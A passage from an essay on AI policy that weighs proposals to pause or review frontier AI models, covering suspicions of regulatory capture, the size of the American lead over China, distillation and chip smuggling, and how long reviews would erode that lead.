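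This is partly why critics distrust leading companies that ask for regulation. Karpf notes that Anthropic made its proposals while it was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Berkowitz quotes Sacks as warning that if the companies didn't slow down by themselves, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks also accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The suspicion is reasonable, and it is a good argument against letting leading developers write the standard or choose the reviewers, but it doesn't show that the standard would be bad for everyone else.

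### The lead over China

After 1962, American drug companies increasingly launched new drugs abroad before selling them at home. An AI developer could respond to a default halt the same way, unless the rule also covered models trained at home and released abroad. Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because they can keep working while American developers wait for approval.

Amodei accepts this as a limit on his own proposal. In the passage Berkowitz quotes, he writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If the companies slow down by more than that lead, he writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

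The United States may have only a short lead over China. In June, Sacks put it at six to nine months and warned that too much regulation could end it, according to Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took much the same view of Amodei's plan. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having similar second thoughts. Sacks's position is a little awkward because he also invited the two leading American companies to slow down voluntarily, which would shrink the lead just as much as a law would.

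By Sacks's figures, the lead is also shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. A country with a nine-month lead can delay for nine months before its rival catches up, so the rest of the time would have to come from slowing China down.

A domestic halt might do some of that. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. Anthropic's account of the competition gives this argument some support. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Yet Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones, which Anthropic attributes partly to copying from American models and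 partly to smuggled chips and the use of American computing power through data centres abroad. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in this explanation.

The next table shows how much copying affects how long the American lead lasts. It assumes the United States is eight months ahead, meaning China would need eight months at its present speed to reach today's American level. The lead then lasts eight months divided by the difference between the two countries' speeds.

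| American progress | Chinese progress | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Half speed | Full speed | 16 months |
| Half speed | Three-quarters speed | 32 months |
| None | Full speed | 8 months |
| None | Half speed | 16 months |

Chinese developers could catch up with the American models by copying alone, but they would need their own research to overtake them. Nobody outside China can say with much confidence how fast that research would go without American models to learn from. A halt that blocks a model's release immediately makes that model harder to distil. If the halt blocks only new training, anyone can still copy the existing models, which stay on sale.

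A halt could also help bring about an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause before negotiating, to show China that it is serious. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but would keep export controls on chips. He welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September. The hotline is much less than a shared halt, but it suggests that they can reach some agreement.

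Countries may find it easier to share a rule based on safety cases than a moratorium. China could apply the same standard to its own models without stopping on the same day as the United States, and each country would have its own reasons for not wanting a model it can't control. Either might still suspect the other of approving weak safety cases, so they would need some of the inspections that any other agreement would require.

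Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how much the lead is worth. He agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead is in, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. His questions are a good challenge to the view that a few months' lead is decisive, but they don't show that falling years behind would be harmless.

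The length of a halt affects a country's lead more than whether a law requires one. If every model is held for a three-month review while the developer works on the next one, each release comes three months late, but the country loses three months of its lead in total. The delays add up only if developers need the model under review to build its successor. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

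Delays of that size would be shorter than even Sacks's estimate of the lead over China. But refusing every frontier model for several years would use up that lead, unless China also stopped or turned out to depend very heavily on copying.
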